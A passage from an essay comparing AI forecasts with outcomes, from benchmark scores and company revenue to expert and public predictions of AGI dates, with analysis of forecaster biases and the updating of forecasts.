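| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
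| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.4 hours | About 7 hours by November |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The three test scores at the top of the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers a survey by the website AI Digest. FrontierMath contains original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve, OSWorld tests whether a model can operate an ordinary computer, and Cybench is a set of hacking challenges. These are the fairest comparisons in the table because the forecasts were for a fixed date and could have proved too high or too low. AI matched the forecast on one test and comfortably beat it on the other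 two.

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of its timing. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that some people answered before OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored 24%, in December 2024. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was already out of date by the end of 2024. Those who answered later had seen the new score and raised their forecasts. Forecasts of a year's progress are apparently more accurate when made just after a jump in performance than just before one.

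LEAP's three groups gave nearly the same forecasts for the time horizon at the end of 2026: 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the survey was still open when METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. The November figure of about seven hours, twice what the experts expected, is an estimate from METR's longer 50% horizon, on newer tasks. When the horizon doubles roughly every four months, a forecast that is too low by a factor of two is about four months behind. An error of thirty percentage points on a test can also amount to only a few months if scores are rising quickly.

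Todd's FrontierMath forecast was further off. He expected AI to score 97% in 2030, and it reached 94% more than three years early. He was still more optimistic than most of the panel. He blames two mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, he often set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

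Todd concludes from comparisons like these that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the last 18 months the most, while AI experts came somewhat closer. Company heads slightly overestimated it. He thinks someone would have done well by taking what company heads said would happen in six months and expecting it to take six to eighteen. *AI 2027* also did well, since events have moved 70–90% as fast as in its scenario, although company revenue has grown faster than it predicted.

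Todd's selection favours this ranking in several ways. Many of the questions are about mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest, and few are about robots, persuasion or running a business. The period covers a single run of fast progress, so anyone who habitually guessed high would look good. Company heads also rarely give probabilities or exact tests, and the rule that lets a six-month forecast take three times as long is lenient. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the comparison favours his own view, though he also publishes his misses.

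Superforecasters may have had no special advantage over experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups on the questions from the 2022 tournament that have been settled. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely disasters. On questions about AI's test scores, predicting no change would have done very badly, while continuing the recent trend would have done better than most people's forecasts.

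### Predictions that were too early

The AI Forecast Ledger gives almost the opposite impression from Todd's comparison. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven predictions, one as a hit and four as misses. It aims to record "the loudest public predictions about AI", and people who predict something dramatic for next year get more attention than people who expect it in 2050.

Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. He set no test, but the prediction was wrong on any natural reading. At that point the best models failed most FrontierMath problems, which the people who wrote them could solve, and had much shorter time horizons than a professional programmer.

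Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The Ledger marks this forecast as missed, and it clearly was for the software industry as a whole. Amodei later said that it had come true for many teams at Anthropic. The forecast would have been nearly right if it had covered only Anthropic, but he didn't limit it that way at the time.

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger counts this as a miss, presumably because no such change was visible by December. That verdict is too harsh, because a statement that something may happen is hard to refute, which is a fault in the prediction and a reason not to score it.

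In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the most famous mistaken forecast about jobs when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, a rise of 17.3%, and there is still a shortage. By the Ledger's test, which is whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, he was plainly wrong. His forecast was also about ability, which employment figures can't settle. Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of reading images and got the timing wrong. Radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and answer for the diagnosis, so a program could read scans better than they do without replacing them.

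Ratings of Ray Kurzweil's predictions have varied widely depending on who assessed them. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct. When Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the 2009 list to volunteers, they rated a little over 40% as true or weakly true. A later group of volunteers rated more than half of the predictions for 2019 as simply false.

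Many of the incorrect predictions concern products and habits. Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would create most of their text by speaking to a computer and would routinely use translating telephones. Phone translation became common about a decade later than he predicted. His prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029 sounded much wilder in 1999, but it now looks better than most of his predictions about gadgets.

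### Dates that work the other way round

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored it every New Year since. Many items have a "no earlier than" date. For instance, he predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. Such a prediction can fail only if the event happens before that date, so each year without the event counts in his favour.

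Brooks has nevertheless found that he was too optimistic about several items, especially in transport. He also predicted that the next big idea in AI after deep learning would win general attention between 2023 and 2027, and he counts the wave of language models that followed ChatGPT as fulfilling that prediction. His timing was reasonable, though language models are a form of deep learning. His predictions have done well on machines that have to work in the physical world, but they cover much less of mathematics and programming, where recent forecasts have erred most.

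Researchers outside robotics also made the kind of mistake Brooks warns about. In the first large survey of machine-learning researchers, in 2016, the median forecast was that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in about six years. No robot could do so in 2022. The same researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was writing them in 2022.

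Marcus has put money on his doubts. At the end of 2024 he agreed a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on the ten challenges he had just set. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above:

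20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

Marcus therefore has much better odds than in an even bet, and he could win even if AI does seven of the ten challenges. Several challenges require work of prize-winning quality, including books, film scripts and a Nobel-calibre discovery made with little or no human help. The Navier–Stokes proof comes close to such a discovery, if mathematics counts. The bet is still open, with a year to go.

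### Slower effects on jobs and output

Forecasts of large economic effects have taken longer to come true than forecasts of ability. Most of the people in Todd's comparison correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, but their forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low.

The two results are compatible because AI was still a small part of the economy. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, less than a thousandth of world output, which is well over $100 trillion. Their revenue could double and still be too small to notice in the growth figures, unless customers gained many times what they paid. Workers were using AI for only 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025. If it made those tasks twice as fast, it would save about 2.9% of working time, and workers would spend some of that checking the results.

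The same delay could affect AGI forecasts that depend on the market. LEAP's definition requires a commercial product at a limited price, so its experts could greatly underestimate what AI can do and still be less wrong about the year their milestone arrives. Shane Legg's definition of minimal AGI has no such requirement. If forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities in general as badly as they underestimated its ability in mathematics, minimal AGI is the milestone they are most likely to have dated too late.

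## How far expert dates can be trusted

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes, but there are indirect tests. If experts know something about the timing, they should roughly agree, and their dates should change in response to news, not just because another year has gone by.

### Ninety-five predictions

By 2012 Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for MIRI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used those 95 to ask whether experts had any skill at forecasting when it would arrive.

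Stuart Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the year by which the person gave AI a 50% chance of arriving, if they named one, the midpoint of a range, or the median answer of a poll. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for something short of human level, he used that date. These rules can distort what people meant. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later check of the same collection, gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same, but Armstrong's method could place their predictions fifty years apart.

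The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Even without the dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years, according to Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. In the 2012 paper, 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A cynical explanation is that predicting AI in twenty years makes a researcher's work look important, and the researcher will have retired before anyone can check.

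Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had used a column that recorded how each person reached a date, in which "expert authority" meant that the prediction relied on an expert's judgment without further reasons. Experts who gave reasons, such as Ben Goertzel, therefore counted as non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 *Life* article with the disputed Minsky quotation, counted as an expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were in both groups.

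Both men accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by what people actually did:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though the numbers are tiny. The 54% is probably seven of 13 people. The cluster remains among AGI researchers and futurists, is weaker among other AI researchers, and is absent among everyone else.

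In 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still quoted the mistaken finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions", even though it had already been corrected. Sotala (2016), in his post *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argues that the general case against expert dates still stands, because experts contradict each other and many past predictions have failed. He is right that these points don't depend on the spreadsheet. But the correction removes the only direct evidence that experts know no more than anyone else. The new table doesn't show that they know more, either, because bias could explain the differences between the groups.

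AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, poll results and entries that weren't really about general AI, which barely changed the median. People writing before and after 2000 expected similar waits, but this is only weak evidence that the expected wait stays the same over time, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other. All six predictions made before 1980 gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, the probability of this would be 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%, so the people who made public predictions in those years were probably unusually hopeful.

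### Little chance to learn

Psychologists have found that the quality of expert judgment depends more on the task than on the person. Experts do well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, then makes another forecast. Someone who forecasts AGI gets one outcome, perhaps decades later, and people may still argue about whether it has happened, as Jensen Huang and Shane Legg did in September 2026.

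Knowing a lot about AI also doesn't make someone a practised forecaster. In their 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues included a few questions about the near future, such as whether fully self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2021. Of 157 experts, 41 gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%. People who are used to having their forecasts scored rarely claim such certainty, because a single miss would lower their score so much.

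The early history of AI shows that credentials can be a poor guide to who will forecast well. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop included people who had designed computers and knew what the machines could do. They divided the problem into sensible parts and thought ten people could make "a significant advance" on one or more of them in a summer. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, predicted that the field's early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, particularly with ambiguous language and context. Armstrong and colleagues judge that by every reasonable measure the organisers should have been the better forecasters, yet Dreyfus was much closer to the truth about the following decades. But he went too far in suggesting that computers might be near the limit of their abilities.

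Some kinds of work are easier to predict than others. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which needs only effort and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, at least on projects they aren't working on themselves. Insight is harder to predict, and Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example, since mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Four months before the hypothesis was proved in November 2026, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was still in the 2040s.

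But that proof and OpenAI's October results suggest that computing power can now produce some insights. If the same becomes true of AI research, insight will become more like grind, and the arrival of AGI will be easier to predict. Anyone who uses this argument still has to show that computing power can produce ideas about AI as it does proofs.

Experts can forecast more accurately by writing down a model and taking their forecast from it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from Kurzweil's record that his trend lines deserve more trust than his judgment, because the trends were reasonably accurate while he greatly overrated his own accuracy. Writing down a model also lets other people correct it, as they did with Ajeya Cotra's, which they could not do with a hunch.

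### Reasons to expect early dates

Self-selection alone can make a field look too optimistic. Suppose a thousand equally well-informed people expect AGI at dates spread evenly between 2030 and 2110, with a median of 2070. All 250 who expect it before 2050 become AGI researchers, but only a third of the other 750 do. The field then has 500 members with a median of 2050, twenty years earlier than the median of the original group, although none of them has reasoned badly.

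In public predictions made since 2000, the median date for AGI was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that the effect of selection may be about this large. The 18-year gap is probably an upper limit on the bias between the two groups, since AGI researchers may also know things that others don't. Selection matters less when a date comes from an explicit calculation, because outsiders can check the steps.

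Optimism about one's own project is harder to find in the data. If it were strong, company founders should give the earliest dates. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' regression, people in other jobs expected to wait about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as founders for a single system able to do 90% of human tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For a system able to do 99% of tasks, there was no consistent difference. Attending the AGI conference had a much clearer effect than any job did.

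Publication also biases forecasts toward earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it in their books, and the other five have no reason to. Someone who collects the predictions from all ten books will find a median in the 2020s, although the writers' actual median is 2050. This bias probably helps explain why, in AI Impacts' comparisons, polls tended to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people.

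One theory is that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, who edited the magazine *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Pattie Maes of MIT had looked up people who publicly predicted that we would one day copy our minds into computers. She found that each expected it around the year they would turn seventy, but according to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

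The Maes-Garreau law fits predictions of human-level AI poorly. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The law also implies that older people should predict much shorter waits, because they have less time left, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. Kurzweil does fit the law, since he will turn 81 in 2029, the year he predicts, but a few people in any large group would fit by chance. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that the law could hold for predictions about copying minds but not for those about human-level AI, because copying a mind would save its owner directly, whereas human-level AI might not.

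A broader test of wishful thinking, proposed on the same page, is whether people who expect AI to turn out well also expect it sooner. The poll of 2012–13 allows a rough version of this test. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the people at AGI-12, who gave the earliest dates, on average put a 28% chance on an extremely good outcome and 24% on an existential catastrophe. The averages for the most cited AI authors were 20% and 8%. The AGI researchers therefore thought an extremely good outcome somewhat more likely, but they also thought a catastrophe three times as likely. Some had come to Oxford for a conference on the risks of AGI, which would raise the catastrophe figure, but people who mainly wanted good news would be unlikely to answer this way.

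### The same wait, for different reasons

Subtracting the year of a survey from its 50% date gives the wait its respondents expected:

| Survey | 50% date | Years ahead | Main reason for the change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | 2040 | 31 | |
| AGI-12 | 2040 | 28 | Three years passed |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2061 | 45 | Different people and a harder milestone |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2060 | 38 | Six years passed |
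| ESPAI 2023 | 2047 | 24 | Researchers changed their minds |
| LEAP 2026 | 2050 | 24 | Different people and a different milestone |

(LEAP's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption the date is about 2057, or 31 years ahead.)

The first and last surveys both produced a forecast of 31 years, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that AGI is still as far away as it was in 2009. The first figure is from enthusiasts predicting when a machine would pass the Turing test, while the last is from a mixed panel predicting when a cheap commercial product would beat the top tenth of professionals.

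Differences between the surveys could explain most of the jump from 28 years in 2012 to 45 in 2016, so it doesn't mean that AGI moved further away. When the most cited AI authors answered the AGI-12 question in 2013, they gave a median date of 2050, 37 years ahead. About nine of the 17 extra years could therefore come from asking mainstream researchers, and much of the rest probably comes from the stricter definition of HLMI.

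Comparisons within the ESPAI series are much safer because the question stayed the same. The series' forecasts barely moved between 2016 and 2022, and a 2019 survey by a different team, GovAI, fits that pattern. It recruited from the same two conferences and got 2059, according to the catalogue kept by AI Impacts. The 13-year shift in 2023 is the clearest change in expert opinion in the table.

### When a change of date is reasonable

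A sound forecaster can expect to change their mind but can't know in which direction. Anyone who is sure of being more optimistic next year already has a reason to be more optimistic today. In symbols, where "news" is some development that may or may not happen:

chance today = P(news) × chance after news + P(no news) × chance after no news

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040. She thinks there is a 30% chance that next year's models will be surprisingly good, which would raise her estimate to 71%. If they aren't, she must lower it to 41%, because 0.3 × 0.71 + 0.7 × 0.41 = 0.50. Her estimate will probably fall slightly but may rise much more, and on average the changes cancel out.

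This rule applies to the chance of AGI *by a fixed year*. A median date drifts later even without news. The AGI-12 group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the share used up by 2026 is:

10 + 40 × (4 ÷ 18) ≈ 18.9%

That leaves 81.1%, and the new median is where half of it has been used:

18.9 + 81.1 ÷ 2 ≈ 59.4%

2040 + 25 × (59.4 − 50) ÷ 40 ≈ 2046

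So someone who adopted the group's forecast in 2012, and has since learned only that HLMI hasn't arrived, should now forecast 2046. Over 14 years, the date has moved six years later and the remaining wait has shrunk from 28 years to 20. The chance of arrival by 2040 has fallen from 50% to 38%. This is consistent with the rule because the 2012 forecast also included a 19% chance that HLMI would have arrived by now, and 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50.

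A forecaster who says every year that AGI is twenty years away isn't necessarily foolish. For someone who thinks AGI needs one lucky discovery, with a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year, the median wait stays at twenty years until the discovery arrives. On that view, the chance of seeing no AGI in the 70 years after the Dartmouth workshop was about 9%, which is unlucky but plausible. But so many years without the discovery are also evidence that the yearly chance is lower than 3.4%, so without good news the expected wait should have grown. People who kept saying twenty years either had some good news or failed to account for the years that had passed without AGI.

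The same calculation shows how much of an actual revision came from news. It takes the old forecast, removes the years that have passed and assumes that probability keeps accumulating at the same rate just after the old median:

| Forecast | Revised in | Date expected without news | Actual new date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016: 2061 | 2022 | 2064 | 2060 |
| Cotra, 2020: 2050 | 2022 | 2050 | 2040 |
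| ESPAI 2022: 2060 | 2023 | 2061 | 2047 |

All three new dates are earlier than the passage of time alone would have made them. The Metaculus forecast moved even more, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A big revision is reasonable if the news was big. ChatGPT surprised nearly everyone at once, so the many forecasts that moved together may reflect a single surprise. A long run of separate surprises that all pointed the same way would be strong evidence of bad forecasting, because after the first few the forecasters should have allowed for the next.

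There is some evidence that forecasters repeatedly err in the same direction. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt held a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on MATH (a set of competition problems) and MMLU (a broad exam). Their predictions were far too low, and they were too low again in his follow-up contest for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters. Benjamin Todd's method of splitting the difference between the old pace of progress and the new one produces this pattern, because a forecaster who uses it must keep revising in the same direction.

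Daniel Kokotajlo's recent record looks healthier. Since January 2025 his and his group's dates have moved later twice and then earlier twice. A forecaster whose next move nobody can guess is behaving as the rule requires. (Four moves are too few to prove much.)

This also means that past revisions are not, by themselves, a reason to expect similar ones. Researchers' dates came forward by 13 years in one year, but if the researchers forecast soundly, that doesn't help predict their next revision. If they habitually react too slowly, a reader can reasonably expect AGI somewhat earlier than they do, but the argument for that has to rest on a pattern of errors like the one in Steinhardt's contests.

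### What short-range accuracy is worth

The researchers surveyed in 2016 did rather well on nearby milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts six that they predicted too early and six too late, mostly by a little, so they showed no overall bias towards optimism or pessimism. But the same survey put high-level machine intelligence about 45 years away and full automation of labour about 120 years away. The good record on small milestones doesn't help anyone choose between those two dates.

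Two people can agree about the next few years and disagree completely about what comes after. Suppose Dora and Emil both predict METR's time horizons perfectly. Dora thinks AGI will arrive once the horizon reaches a working year, which would take less than two years at the current pace. Emil thinks AI must also learn on the job as people do, and expects that to take until 2060. They will score identically on every question about time horizons, so we can't use those scores to tell whose AGI date deserves more trust.

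Short-range results do count when an AGI date depends on them. If Emil had chosen 2060 because he expected time horizons to stop growing in 2025, he would already have lost his main reason for that date. Before giving weight to a forecaster's record, it helps to ask which of their short-range predictions would change their AGI date if it failed. If they can't name one, scoring those predictions won't test the date.

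It is also hard to decide whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the technology, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise over the other. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

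### Combining the groups

The median of a pool of forecasts depends on who is in the pool. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, made this point about MIRI's collection of predictions. AGI researchers were a tiny part of the field but made 13 of the 41 predictions since 2000. The median of all 41 was 2042, while the median for other AI researchers alone was 2051.

It is better to treat each group as one opinion, convert the opinions to the same milestone, and average the chances they give for a particular year. Suppose that, after this conversion, company heads give AGI an 80% chance by 2035, forecasting sites give 50% and academic researchers give 15%:

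| Weighting | Combined chance by 2035 |
|---|---|
| All three equal | 48% |
| Researchers count double | 40% |
| Company heads count double | 56% |

How much weight to give each group of experts is a matter of judgment. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Todd's 2025 review for 80,000 Hours, argues against dismissing company heads, because they see the next systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Todd suspects that their forecasts are too early, but perhaps by only a few years. Self-selection and financial interests are reasons to give company heads less weight, but academic researchers have repeatedly underestimated progress, which is a reason not to rely on them alone.

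Agreement between groups of forecasters is weaker evidence than it is usually taken to be, because they read the same news and each other's forecasts, so their dates are not independent. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore said that his law about computer chips became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" once every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the curve. Early dates for AGI attract money and talent in the same way, which may bring AGI closer. If it does arrive early, it will be hard to separate the optimists' foresight from the effect of their forecasts.
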